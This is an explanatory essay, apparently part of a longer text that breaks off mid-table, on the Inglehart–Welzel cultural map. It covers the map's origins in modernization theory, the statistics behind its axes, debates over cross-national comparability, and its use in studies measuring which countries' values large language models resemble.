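# The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and the ranking of societies in AI cultural-alignment studies

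## The cultural map, modernization theory and three meanings of ranking

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map is a chart on which political scientists plot countries by the values their people report in surveys. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival to self-expression values. Ronald Inglehart published an early version in 1997 and revised it with Christian Welzel in 2005. In the 2020s, AI researchers began using the map to assess whose values a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) resembles.

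Tao, Viberg and colleagues put ten survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, later extended to newer models) and plotted the answers among those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o, the newest of the five, was about 0.2 units from Finland and Andorra on the chart. It was farthest from Jordan (4.10 units), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Tao and colleagues treated this as a fault in the model, a bias toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

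Taken by itself, the result shows only that Jordanians' average answers to ten questions differ a good deal from a chatbot's. But the chart's axes have names, so a reader also learns that the chatbot is "secular-rational" while Jordan is "traditional" and preoccupied with "survival". Those words come from a theory of how societies develop, and they affect how others describe the finding. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a distance from values "characteristic of much of the Global South". It also puts every tested model in the secular-rational half of the chart, which goes further than Tao and colleagues, who found GPT-3 and GPT-4 close to the global average on that axis. The models in the original study are now old, but *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the same chart to test newer ones.

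### The survey and the chart

The positions on the map come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of people's values in about 100 countries. It grew out of the European Values Study, which began in 1981 and at first covered mostly developed societies. Inglehart, then at the University of Michigan, helped lead the effort to extend the survey to the rest of the world. From the start, he and his colleagues wanted to use it to test a hypothesis about modernization, that economic and technological change was transforming the basic values of people in industrialized societies. Seven waves ran between 1981 and 2022, and fieldwork for the eighth began in January 2024, according to the European University Institute (EUI) library guide.

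AI studies usually use the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which merge the WVS with the European Values Study and keep the questions that both programmes have asked at least once. The European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022* reports 666,907 interviews from 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories. The World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* reports 452 surveys and 115 countries and territories, using an earlier edition of the joint list of variables.

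Not all of these countries appear on the chart. Tao and colleagues began with 112 and dropped five that lacked valid answers to one or more of the ten questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* used a stricter rule that left 88, mainly because several European countries had gaps in their data. Tao and colleagues took each country's most recent data from between 2005 and 2022, so neighbouring dots may represent interviews conducted many years apart.

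Countries higher on the map are more secular-rational, and countries further right place more emphasis on self-expression. At the bottom, people attach great importance to religion, defer to authority, take pride in the nation and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. These attitudes are weaker toward the top. On the left, people give priority to economic and physical security and tend to distrust outsiders. Toward the right, they put more weight on personal autonomy, tolerance (of foreigners and gay people, for example), trust in others and a say in public decisions. A country's position is a statistical summary of its average answers to the ten questions.

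A press release on the map, carried by the German science news service idw, gives examples from two opposite corners: Egypt, Morocco and Qatar at the lower left, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway at the upper right. In the other two corners, much of Latin America combines traditional values with self-expression values, while Russia and Bulgaria combine secular-rational values with survival values. The United States stands well below other rich countries on the vertical axis because of its religiosity and national pride. This difference matters when someone calls a chatbot's values "American".

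The map also groups countries into coloured cultural zones. The World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* (2020) has, among others, a Confucian zone, a Latin American zone and an African-Islamic zone stretching from Ghana and Mali to Uzbekistan and Bangladesh. Some of these names refer to a religion and others to a language or a region. In *Theory and Method* (2002), an early critique, the sociologist Max Haller objected that Inglehart's sorting of countries into zones was not very consistent. This objection matters for AI studies that report a model's bias by zone. It matters less for measures of distance to single countries, which do not depend on the zones.

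### Postwar modernization theory and its critics

Social scientists were using the word "traditional" well before anyone drew the map. After the Second World War, American scholars began to study the societies of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Government agencies and private foundations funded this work because the Cold War had made these places important to them. The scholars had almost no earlier research to build on, as Tipps (1973) observed in *Modernization Theory and the Comparative Study of Societies*, and they fell back on the Western habit of likening social change to the growth of an organism. Their work led to modernization theory, the family of theories that say economic development brings predictable changes in culture and politics.

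Two books gave modernization theory its popular form. Daniel Lerner's *The Passing of Traditional Society* (1958), on the Middle East, linked modernity to such things as migration to cities, literacy, mass media and political participation. Walt Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, described a sequence of stages from traditional society to high mass consumption. Other theorists named the stages differently, but according to Tipps, most of them defined modernization as a set of shifts between opposites: from subsistence farming to industry, from status by birth to status by achievement, from extended to nuclear families, and from religious to secular ideologies. Decades later, the last of these shifts became the vertical axis of the map, now supported by survey data.

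EBSCO's *Modernization Theory* summarizes the theory's proponents as holding that modern values could replace traditional ones and that a country needed this replacement in order to develop. Immanuel Wallerstein, a sociologist and fierce opponent of the theory, described it in *The Rise and Future Demise of World-Systems Analysis* (1997) as the claim that states at earlier stages "could, would, and should" end up as copies of the most advanced state. "Could" is a claim about what is possible, "would" is a forecast and "should" is advice, and one can accept the forecast without accepting the advice.

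Wallerstein also explained why intelligent people found the scheme attractive. Specialists on the new states needed to say that general social science applied there, but also that conditions were different enough to require specialists. Stages let them say both, because in this scheme every state follows the same path but is at a different point on it. The scheme was also useful in practice, since an adviser who knew a government's stage could tell it how to reach the next one.

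By the mid-1960s, objections to modernization theory were accumulating. The historical sociologist Reinhard Bendix accepted that any before-and-after comparison requires two lists of attributes. But in *Towards a Definition of Modernization* (1966), he warned that such lists exaggerate and simplify, and that they don't show how strongly a given society has any of the attributes. Tipps combined the scattered criticisms into a general case. He noted that some authors used "modernization" as a synonym for industrialization, which made the term redundant. He accused the majority, who contrasted tradition with modernity, of ethnocentrism for judging nations' progress by how close they came to the institutions and values of Western, and especially Anglo-American, societies.

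Tao and colleagues also measure closeness to a set of largely Western values, but they treat it as a flaw in the model, whereas the theorists Tipps criticized treated it as a merit in a nation.

Tipps also made empirical criticisms, which have aged better than the polemics about American foreign policy around them. Modernization theorists looked for the causes of change inside each society and so left out conquest, colonial rule, trade and foreign capital. They defined tradition as whatever was not modern, rather than by observing actual societies. This put very different peoples into one category and made them look static, because only change in a Western direction counted. Former colonies fitted neither category. Wallerstein's essay "Modernization: Requiescat in Pace" (1976) took the point about outside causes furthest. The chapter *Modernization* (2008), in a Cambridge history of the social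 sciences, recounts that he dismissed the whole enterprise as "comparative measurements of non-comparable and non-autonomous entities". If the world economy makes some countries rich and others poor at the same time, then poor countries are not at an earlier stage of the path that rich countries took.

These attacks settle less than their tone suggests, as Tipps acknowledged. He wrote that a theory that flatters the people who thought of it should be checked carefully but isn't false for that reason, and that any replacement would have its own biases. The empirical objections are stronger, but most of them apply to a particular version of modernization theory, in which every society changes from within and moves toward one Western endpoint. They leave room for a more modest theory in which growing wealth tends to push values in a certain direction, other things being equal.

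Inglehart set out to supply one. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), he and Wayne Baker effectively conceded at the outset that modernization theory had fared badly in recent decades. They proposed a revision in which development shifts values while a society's religious and political heritage continues to shape them. The cultural map incorporates this revision. Inglehart and Welzel wrote in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) that their theory led them to expect two dimensions, one associated with industrialization and the other with the postindustrial economy. Wallerstein had already noticed attempts in the 1990s to make modernization theory respectable again, and he thought them rather weak.

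### Three meanings of ranking

Critics who say that the map ranks societies and defenders who reply that it only measures them often mean different things by "ranking". The word can have at least three meanings here.

*Order on a scale* means one society scores higher than another on a measured quantity, which implies nothing about time or worth. *Order in time* means one society's values are an earlier stage on a path of change that other societies have followed further. *Order of worth* means one society's values are better than another's.

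Height can illustrate the difference between the three meanings of ranking. If Sara is 150 centimetres tall and her cousin Tom is 165, Tom ranks higher on the scale. Sara isn't necessarily at an earlier stage of growth, because she may be thirty and Tom fourteen. If she is instead eleven and will pass 165 centimetres in a few years, she is at an earlier stage than Tom, but that doesn't make Tom a better person.

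Order on a scale is the easiest of the three meanings to find on the map. The Swedish Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* describes the horizontal axis as a "ranking" from pure survival to quality of life, trust and self-realization. Finland scores higher than Jordan on both axes, and if the survey measures the same thing in both countries, this is a factual difference between their averages. But the two axes do not produce a single ranking. Russia scores higher than most of Latin America on the vertical axis and lower on the horizontal one, so neither is higher overall unless someone decides how to weight the two axes.

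Treating the ranking as an order in time requires more evidence. We know that short children become taller because people have measured the same children repeatedly. For countries, we would need repeated surveys of the same societies and some reason to think that those now at the lower left will follow the route of the others. Without that evidence, the analyst is treating different societies as stages in the development of a single one. Nineteenth-century evolutionists did this openly, regarding peoples at supposedly earlier stages as "contemporary ancestors", a phrase that Nederveen Pieterse (1991) recalls in *Dilemmas of development discourse*. Welzel's own claim is milder and testable. He says in the idw release that as a population grows richer, better educated and longer-lived, its descendants become more secular and self-confident in their moral values.

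An order of worth requires a standard of what is good, which no survey can supply. Many people have such a standard and would apply it to some of what the map measures. Someone who believes that gay people deserve equal treatment will think a tolerant answer better than an intolerant one, and may be right. But that judgment depends on the argument for equal treatment, and would hold even if tolerance were declining everywhere or had nothing to do with wealth. A devout reader can accept the same data and regard a move up the vertical axis, from traditional to secular-rational values, as a loss.

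An AI study that uses only the distances on the map commits itself to very little about ranking in any of the three senses. The gap between GPT-4o and Jordan is the length of a straight line, which stays the same if both axes are flipped along with their labels. A researcher who wanted only to know whose answers a model's answers resemble could work without ordering societies. But researchers seldom stop at the distance. They explain the axes to readers, call a model's answers traditional or secular, and sometimes make a position on the chart a training target. Each of these steps can introduce a claim about time or worth that nobody has argued for.

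## How survey answers become positions on the map

Interviewers ask ten fairly ordinary questions, on subjects such as God, happiness and petitions, and a calculation turns the answers into two coordinates. The labels on the map's axes do not come from the questionnaire. Researchers make several choices in this process, and some of them affect which societies end up "higher" and what "higher" means.

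### The ten questions

The questions in the table are shortened from *World Value Survey Data*, an undated guide to the survey's variables, and from the prompts that Tao and colleagues gave the GPT models. The last two columns give loadings from *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*. A loading is the correlation between the answers to a question and the finished axis. A loading of 1 would mean that the answers match the axis perfectly, and 0 that the two are unrelated.

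| Axis | Indicator | Question and possible answers | Answer that counts as traditional or survival | Loading, country averages | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Importance of God | How important is God in your life? (1 to 10) | Very important | .91 | .70 |
| Vertical | Autonomy index | Which qualities should children learn at home? (up to five from a list) | Obedience and religious faith, rather than independence and determination | .88 | .61 |
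| Vertical | Abortion | Is it justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | Never | .82 | .61 |
| Vertical | National pride | How proud are you of your nationality? (1 very, 4 not at all) | Very proud | .81 | .60 |
| Vertical | Respect for authority | Would more of it be good or bad, or don't you mind? | Good | .73 | .51 |
| Horizontal | Post-materialism index | Which two of four national aims matter most? | Order and stable prices, rather than more say for the people and free speech | .87 | .59 |
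| Horizontal | Happiness | How happy are you, all things together? (1 very, 4 not at all) | Not happy | .81 | .59 |
| Horizontal | Homosexuality | Is it justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | Never | .77 | .58 |
| Horizontal | Petitions | Have you signed one, might you, or would you never? | Would never | .74 | .54 |
| Horizontal | Trust | Can most people be trusted, or must you be careful? | Must be careful | .46 | .44 |

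Two of the indicators combine several choices. For the autonomy index, the guide codes each quality as 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not, then subtracts the codes for independence and determination from those for religious faith and obedience. Someone who picks faith and obedience but neither of the other two scores (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, and someone with the opposite choices scores +2. The other qualities on the list, such as good manners and hard work, don't affect the index. For the post-materialism index, a respondent who chooses order and stable prices scores 1, one who chooses more say and free speech scores 3, and one who chooses one from each pair scores 2.

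Squaring a question's loading gives the share of the differences in answers that its axis reproduces. Between countries, this share is about 83 percent for the importance of God and about 21 percent for trust. Trust is therefore rather loosely connected to its axis, although it appears in nearly every description of the self-expression pole.

Inglehart's 1997 analysis used twenty-two questions. He and Welzel cut the number to ten because a country drops out of the analysis if even one question is missing, and because they wanted questions that all four waves of the survey had asked in the same format. The short version of each axis correlates at .95 or .96 with the longer version, so the cut changed the axes little. They conceded that the ten questions are not necessarily the most sensitive indicators.

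Some gaps remained. The 1995 survey in Bangladesh, for example, did not ask about homosexuality, so Inglehart and Welzel used the answer from the 2000 survey. In less than 1 percent of cases, no other survey of the country could supply the answer, so they ranked all societies on the most closely related question and gave the country the average of its two neighbours in that ranking.

### From answers to coordinates

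The questions have different scales, so the analyst first standardizes the answers by subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread). A score of +1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the question had three possible answers or ten.

Next, the analyst compresses ten numbers into two. Inglehart and Welzel describe their method as factor analysis. Replications generally use principal component analysis, a close relative, which finds the weighted sum of the standardized answers that varies most. If R is the ten-by-ten table of correlations between the questions, the weights are a vector v that satisfies

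Rv = λv

with the largest possible λ. Mathematicians call v an eigenvector of R and λ its eigenvalue. Ten standardized questions have a total variance of ten, so λ/10 is the share of the total that the weighted sum captures. A further eigenvector gives the sum that captures the most of what remains, and is uncorrelated with the one before.

Suppose the survey had only two questions, one on happiness and one on trust, and countries' average answers correlated at 0.6. The best single summary would add the two standardized scores with equal weights, capturing (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80 percent, of the variance. Countries with happy and trusting people would score high on it. The same idea applies to ten questions, though the arithmetic is longer.

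The two components place every country on a flat surface, but any two perpendicular lines on that surface could serve as axes without changing the arrangement of countries. Inglehart and Welzel chose the axes by varimax rotation, a standard procedure that turns them until, as far as possible, each question loads heavily on one axis and lightly on the other. Five questions then belong to each axis. The rotation puts the question about abortion on the axis with God and authority, and the almost identical-looking question about homosexuality on the axis with happiness and trust.

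De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, applied principal component analysis without rotation to the average answers of 54 countries. The main component mixes questions from both of the map's axes, with importance of God, distrust and reluctance to sign petitions at one end and acceptance of abortion and homosexuality at the other. The second component consists mostly of happiness and post-materialism. They nevertheless kept the map's labels, calling the mixed component "survival" versus "self-expression". They also interpreted moving down the second component as moving toward secular-rational values, although Russia and Ukraine are at the top of it and Russia is secular on Inglehart and Welzel's map.

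Rotation therefore affects whether the chart looks like a ranking. Without rotation, the main component would arrange countries roughly along a single line, with most rich countries toward one end. Rotation splits that line into two axes, so Russia can score high on one and low on the other. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* credits the vertical axis with 46 percent of the variance between countries and the horizontal axis with 25 percent. But the squared loadings of the five horizontal questions alone add up to almost 28 percent, more than the reported 25, so the two figures probably describe the components before rotation. If so, the first unrotated component accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variance that the two axes capture together.

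Researchers also differ over when to average. Inglehart and Welzel averaged the answers within each country and analysed the averages. Tao and colleagues analysed the answers of individuals, with weights to make each sample representative, and averaged afterwards, within each survey year and then across years. They also rescaled the scores, following the World Values Survey Association's instructions:

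x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

Here x is the horizontal position, y the vertical one, and PC1 and PC2 are the two rotated component scores. The formulas are a matter of presentation, but they affect where zero falls and how distances are measured. A person who is exactly average on both components lands at 0.38 on the horizontal axis, so zero on that axis does not mark average opinion. Because 1.81 is larger than 1.61, a one-unit difference in component scores adds about 12 percent more distance horizontally than vertically, and this weighting carries over to any distance between a chatbot and a country measured in these units.

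### Why secular-rational is up

Nothing in the calculation makes Sweden high and Jordan low. If v is an eigenvector of R, then so is −v, because

R(−v) = −Rv = −λv = λ(−v).

Reversing an axis changes neither its eigenvalue nor its share of variance. In the example with two questions, the axis captures 80 percent of the variance whether it runs from happy and trusting to unhappy and distrustful or the other way. Statistical software returns one of the two directions for reasons unrelated to culture, and the analyst may flip it.

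People also chose the names of the axes. The Quality of Government Institute's catalogue of data sources lists the vertical axis from the merged surveys as *REGR factor score 1 for analysis 1*, apparently a statistics program's default label. Inglehart and Welzel named the axis and chose which end would have the higher scores. In the notes to their tables, they call "secular" and "self-expression" the positive poles. In *Exploring the Unknown*, a paper predicting where countries would fall on the map, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) also expected rich societies to shift toward "the positive pole of both dimensions". "Positive" here refers to the sign of the score, though readers could mistake it for praise.

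This convention is harmless in itself, since someone has to decide which way is up, as mapmakers did with north. Inglehart and Welzel chose this direction because their theory of development predicts movement that way. The factor analysis doesn't support the choice, because it would have fitted just as well if they had called the top of the map "irreligious", or put the devout countries there and called them "faithful".

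Coding determines whether a higher number means more or less of something, and even specialists get the direction wrong. The guide *World Value Survey Data* and the 2005 book each list attitudes that go with traditional values, drawing on the same 65 societies. In the guide's list, people in traditional societies think that understanding other people's preferences matters more than expressing their own. The book lists the opposite view, so one of the two must have the item backwards. De Benedictis and colleagues describe Mexico's average happiness score of 1.387 as low happiness and, a few pages later, as high. The second description is correct, because 1 means very happy on the survey's scale, and Mexicans were the happiest of the 54 publics.

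### What the axes explain and what they leave out

Inglehart and Welzel often state that the map's two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries. One dimension explains 46 percent and the other 25 percent, and De Benedictis and colleagues also got a total of 71 percent with their 54 countries. "Explain" here means that you could use a country's two coordinates to reconstruct most of the differences between its average answers and those of other countries, not that the axes cause the answers.

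The 71 percent refers only to the ten questions, out of several hundred in the survey. Inglehart and Welzel chose them because they measured two dimensions that Inglehart had already found, so a high figure was to be expected. They remark that five questions about religion would have produced an even tighter cluster, but that they preferred breadth. When Inglehart analysed more than twenty questions in 1997, the two dimensions accounted for "over half" of the variation between countries. That is still a large share for two dimensions, and a better guide to how much of the wider questionnaire they summarize.

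The figure also refers only to country averages. When Inglehart and Welzel ran the same analysis on individual respondents, the axes explained 26 and 13 percent of the variation, or 39 percent in total. Tao and colleagues found the same total. The two axes therefore leave more than 60 percent of the differences between people's answers unexplained. Inglehart and Welzel point out that part of the drop is noise, because people misunderstand questions or answer carelessly, and these errors cancel out in an average. But averaging also removes real disagreement, such as that between a devout Swede who distrusts strangers and a secular Swede who trusts them, because the map shows only the average for Sweden.

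Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, defended the use of national averages against this kind of worry. They found that nationality explained far more of the variation in these attitudes than education, occupation, income, gender or region. Highly educated Chinese respondents, for instance, differed clearly from highly educated Japanese ones, and highly educated Americans were closer to less educated Americans than to highly educated Europeans. Most nationalities were at least one or two standard deviations away from the Italians, chosen as an example because Italy was near the centre of the map. They compared these national averages with income per head, an average that social scientists readily use.

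This is a good answer to the objection that nations are meaningless units. It doesn't justify conclusions about individuals, and Inglehart and Welzel accept that an individual Italian can fall anywhere on the map. A relationship between two attitudes across countries may also be weaker, or even reversed, among people within a country. This matters for AI studies that prompt a model to answer as "an average human being" from Jordan, because the map shows Jordan's average position but gives little information about how the ten attitudes fit together in any one Jordanian.

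### From "well-being" to "self-expression"

In 1997 Inglehart called the horizontal dimension "survival versus well-being". By 2005 he and Welzel were calling it "survival versus self-expression". The name of the vertical dimension changed less, from traditional versus secular-rational "authority" to traditional versus secular-rational "values". The variable guide, *World Value Survey Data*, lists the five-question horizontal index as the "Survival/Self-expression values index" but still abbreviates it as "SurvWellBe", after the older name.

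Each name fits some of the survey questions better than others. "Well-being" fits happiness, which has one of the highest loadings on the axis, but has little to do with petitions. "Self-expression", the newer name, fits petitions and free speech but makes it harder to see why happiness should count. It also makes the axis sound more like a set of commitments that people hold, whereas well-being is a condition they are in.

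The World Values Survey Association has since described the horizontal axis differently, in *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), as showing how independent people are of obligations to their kin in planning their lives. None of the ten questions is about such obligations. The closest one, on whether children should learn obedience or independence, belongs to the vertical axis.

The label "survival" has stayed the same throughout, and it is the least obvious of the names. People add to a country's survival score when they are unhappy, distrust strangers, refuse to sign petitions or condemn homosexuality, though none of them has said that they care about survival. Only the post-materialism index covers priorities, and even there the "survival" choices are keeping order and fighting rising prices, which a comfortable pensioner might pick in a year of high inflation.

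Happiness is especially hard to call a value, because people who say they are unhappy are reporting how their lives are going. If a lost war makes a population miserable but doesn't change what anyone thinks about free speech, gay people or the trustworthiness of strangers, the country still moves left on the map. A reader of the chart will conclude that its people now hold survival values more strongly.

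Inglehart and Welzel defend the ten questions by saying they are only indicators of something broader. In their account, people who cannot take survival for granted cling to old rules and feel threatened by outsiders, so unhappiness, distrust and intolerance tend to occur together. As evidence for this grouping, *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* shows that a country's survival score correlates at .83 with dissatisfaction over household finances and at .74 with a preference for a safe, well-paid job over a fulfilling one. Both attitudes are much closer to the ordinary meaning of "survival" than petition signing is.

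The label "survival" is therefore a hypothesis about why certain answers go together. It may be right on average but wrong for a particular country. For example, people who grew up among police informers may distrust strangers for reasons that have little to do with poverty, but their distrust still moves the country toward "survival".

The label "rational" at the top of the map has even less support, because no question on the vertical axis is about reason, evidence or science. Inglehart and Welzel's list of further attitudes includes the belief that scientific discoveries will help humanity, but that belief correlates with survival values (.60), which are on the horizontal axis. When an AI study calls a model "secular-rational", this mostly means that the model's answers give little importance to God, national pride and obedience and treat abortion as acceptable.

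### When equal answers mean different things

Even an order on a scale, the most modest of the three kinds of ranking, holds only if the questions work the same way in every country. Lundgren (2015), in *Knowledge production and the World Values Survey*, argues that eagerness for measurable data may lead political scientists to simplify complex social and political realities. She is particularly concerned with the survey's work on the Arab and Muslim world. Statisticians can make at least part of this criticism precise.

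They assume that a person's answer x depends on an underlying value η that nobody observes directly:

x = τ + λη + ε

The loading λ measures how strongly the answer responds to the value (it is not the eigenvalue above, though the literature uses the same letter for both). The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero, and ε is random error. Measurement invariance means that a question has the same λ and τ in every country. If only λ is the same, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things in different countries. To compare countries' averages, they also need τ to be the same.

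Suppose that a survey scores people's readiness to sign petitions from 0 to 10 and uses it to measure how much they want a say in public life. In country A, petitions are routine and people sign them at the supermarket. In country B, the police keep lists of those who sign. The loading is 0.5 in both countries, but the intercept is 4 in A and 1 in B. Now let the people of B want a say more than the people of A do, with averages of 8 and 6 on the underlying value. The average answers will be

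A: 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7

B: 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5

Country A ranks two points above country B on the survey, although people in A care less about having a say. The error term can't account for the wrong order, because it averages out, and larger samples would only make that order look more certain.

The question about God might have the same problem as the one about petitions, because it assumes that religion centres on a god. Someone in Japan who tends an ancestral altar and visits a shrine every New Year might truthfully give God a low score and so appear secular on the map. Missing answers also suggest that questions don't work equally well everywhere. In the data that De Benedictis and colleagues used, about 35 percent of respondents in Yemen gave no valid answer on homosexuality, as did about 30 percent in Algeria on petitions. China had the most missing answers on the importance of God, at 16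 percent. In New Zealand, a rich democracy, the post-materialism index was missing for 32 percent of respondents.

A comparison of answers alone doesn't need invariance. The assumption enters as soon as a researcher writes "values" instead of "answers".

### The dispute over comparability

Inglehart and Welzel argued in 2010 that attitudes linked to modernization should suffer less than most from problems of translation and interpretation across countries, because industrialization, schooling and urban life affect people in broadly similar ways everywhere. They also showed that countries' positions were very stable from one survey wave to the next, with correlations of .95 on the horizontal axis and .92 on the vertical. The European Social Survey, a separate programme, also measured how often people attend religious services in 22 of the same countries, and the two sets of results correlated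 at .97.

These figures show that survey answers are stable enough to take seriously, but they don't establish invariance, because a bias can be stable too. If the police in country B continue to keep lists of people who sign petitions, country A will outrank it in every wave and in every other survey that asks about petitions.

The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst fits the model to all countries at once, forces λ and then τ to be equal across them, and checks how much worse the model fits than when λ and τ may vary. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods applied this kind of test to the survey's value scales in 2016. They concluded that the scales are not comparable across the full range of countries, and that comparisons are safest within a small group of rich democracies. In 2018, Boris Sokolov examined emancipative values, Welzel's later index of support for freedom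 of choice and equality of opportunity, which combines twelve questions in four groups. He argued that the index's measurement model was misspecified and that its scores were also not comparable across countries.

Sokolov's result, the failure of the emancipative values index, is a reason for caution about the map but only indirect evidence against it, because the two share only some of their questions. Both ask about homosexuality and abortion, but the map also uses questions on happiness, trust and God, which the index lacks.

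Welzel, Lennart Brunkert, Stefan Kruse and Inglehart replied that methodologists had overstated the problem and mistaken its cause. When a population's average is close to one end of a fixed scale, its answers have little room to vary, and answers that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. This arithmetic limit makes the test fail even if everyone has understood the question in the same way.

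Figures from De Benedictis and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. On the ten-point scale for homosexuality, Armenia's average was 1.127 and Sweden's was 8.47. An average as low as Armenia's means that at least 87 percent of those who answered chose 1. The largest possible standard deviation is about 1.1 with Armenia's average and 3.4 with Sweden's. A statistical model that requires this question to correlate with others in the same way in both countries is likely to fit badly, but a poor fit wouldn't necessarily mean that Armenians misunderstood the question.

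Welzel and his co-authors also argued that a value index combines several components, much as an index of human development combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so the components need not correlate in the same way in every country. They proposed judging an index by how it relates to other variables. If emancipative values go with democracy across countries, as the theory predicts, then in their view the index measures what it should.

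Bart Meuleman and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop invariance testing, answered each point. They noted that factor models exist for answers in ordered categories, so analysts don't have to use a method that assumes unlimited variation when a scale has fixed ends. They found little theoretical argument for treating values as combinations of separate components. They also objected that correlating national scores with something like democracy presupposes that the scores are comparable, so the correlation can't prove that they are.

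That last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, and petitions show why.

People in a dictatorship have good reason not to sign petitions, so an index that includes petition signing will correlate with democracy partly because repression reduces the number of people who report signing one. In the invented example, country B would score low on both the index and democracy, which would seem to confirm a link between values and democracy.

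If the survival score is just the result of a recipe that combines five answers, it can't explain those answers. A researcher could still report that a country scores low on the combination, but not that its people distrust strangers because they hold survival values.

Differences in how people use the response scale cast more doubt on a ranking when the gaps are small. Sweden's average on homosexuality is more than seven points above Armenia's on a ten-point scale, and no plausible difference in scale use would remove all of that gap. But in the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, and a modest difference in intercepts on one or two questions could reverse that order.

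## How the map's authors read positions as stages of development

Even if the scores are comparable and Swedes do care more about self-expression than Jordanians do, treating Jordan's position as a stage that Sweden has left behind requires an explanation of what moves societies across the map and in which direction. Inglehart worked on such an explanation for more than thirty years, later with Baker and Welzel.

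### Scarcity and upbringing

The account begins with two hypotheses about individuals, which Hines (2006) summarizes in *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, a review for professional forecasters of Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book. The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people who lack food and physical safety give priority to material goals, while people who have them are freer to care about other things. The *socialization hypothesis* is that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions in which they grew up, so they don't revise their priorities whenever their income changes. Hines adds that priorities depend on how secure people feel, rather than on their economic circumstances as such.

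Together, the two hypotheses predict that priorities will change slowly, mainly as younger generations replace older ones. If a country becomes prosperous in 1950 and stays prosperous, the first people to grow up entirely in prosperity turn 18 in 1968. In a survey of adults aged 18 to 77, people born since 1950 make up about half the sample by 1998 if all age groups are the same size. By then the national average has moved about halfway from the old priorities to the new ones, although no individual has changed their mind.

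The survey results fit the generational explanation better than the idea that people become more traditional as they age. According to *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, younger people in rich societies were generally much more secular and more inclined toward self-expression than their elders. In poor societies that had seen little growth over the previous five decades, young and old gave similar answers. If ageing caused the difference, it should have appeared in both rich and poor societies.

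Inglehart also made a testable forecast. The political scientist Hans-Dieter Klingemann recalls in his foreword to *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* that Inglehart predicted in 1971 that post-materialist priorities would spread as new generations grew up. At the time, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by about four to one in the six Western societies he had data for. By 2004 the two groups were about the same size in all six.

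### From farm to factory to office

Inglehart and Welzel connect these individual priorities to the kind of work people do. They expect a society to become more secular-rational as its workers move from farming into industry, and then to shift from survival toward self-expression values as workers move from industry into services.

*Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* associates industrialization with the "secularization of authority", and the later, postindustrial phase with "emancipation from authority". The reasoning about industrialization is roughly that farmers depend on the weather, which nobody controls, while factory workers depend on machines that people built and can repair, so religious explanations lose some of their hold. In this account, officials and experts take over from priests, but people still do as they are told.

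In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel give two reasons for this second shift. Prosperity and the welfare state allow younger people to take survival for granted. Work in a knowledge economy also requires employees to use their own judgment instead of following a routine set by their superiors. People who think for themselves all day at work are likely to do the same when they vote or go to church.

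The two shifts would move a society first up the map and then to the right. This path is more complicated than a ladder, because a society in the first phase isn't moving straight toward Sweden. The claim is also more specific than "rich countries have different values", which makes it easier to test.

### The human development sequence

Inglehart and Welzel then add democracy. In what they call the human development sequence, economic development gives people more resources, which leads them to value self-expression and, in turn, to demand democratic rights. Each step adds to people's ability to choose how to live. For example, a young woman in a village might want to study in the capital. Money and schooling make her able to go, self-expression values make going a priority, and legal rights entitle her to go even if her father objects.

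The last link, from values to democracy, could run the other way, since living in a democracy might teach people to value free expression. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* describes a test using the many countries that became democratic around 1990. Inglehart and Welzel compared the effect of a country's earlier level of democracy on its later self-expression values with the effect of those values on its later level of democracy. The effect of values on democracy was stronger. They also found that the biggest moves toward democracy came where people had wanted more freedom than their institutions allowed.

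The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found instead that neither economic development nor democracy produces the other. They attributed both to lasting features of each country's history. Inglehart and Welzel think this result leaves room for their own view, because deeply rooted attitudes might be among those features. But colonial institutions or systems of land ownership might be too, so the result doesn't favour their explanation over these. Inglehart and Welzel also say that their 2010 article documents correlations and doesn't try to demonstrate causes, although they think earlier research supports a causal reading.

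### Income, work and heritage

The main evidence for the theory as a whole comes from comparing many societies at about the same time. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker used three waves of surveys from 65 societies with about 75 percent of the world's population. They found that richer societies were less attached to absolute norms, and that societies with different religious or political histories remained distinct even at similar levels of development.

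Members of different religions within one society differed much less in their values than societies did from one another. Inglehart and Baker argue that this is because a religious tradition shapes a national culture, which schools and mass media then pass on to everyone, including people of another faith or none.

To separate development from heritage, Inglehart and Baker used regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel also ran regressions, on 64 societies from the 1999–2001 surveys. The table shows what share of the differences between societies each set of factors explains. "Workforce" means the percentage employed in industry for the vertical axis and in services for the horizontal one.

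| Factors in the regression | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
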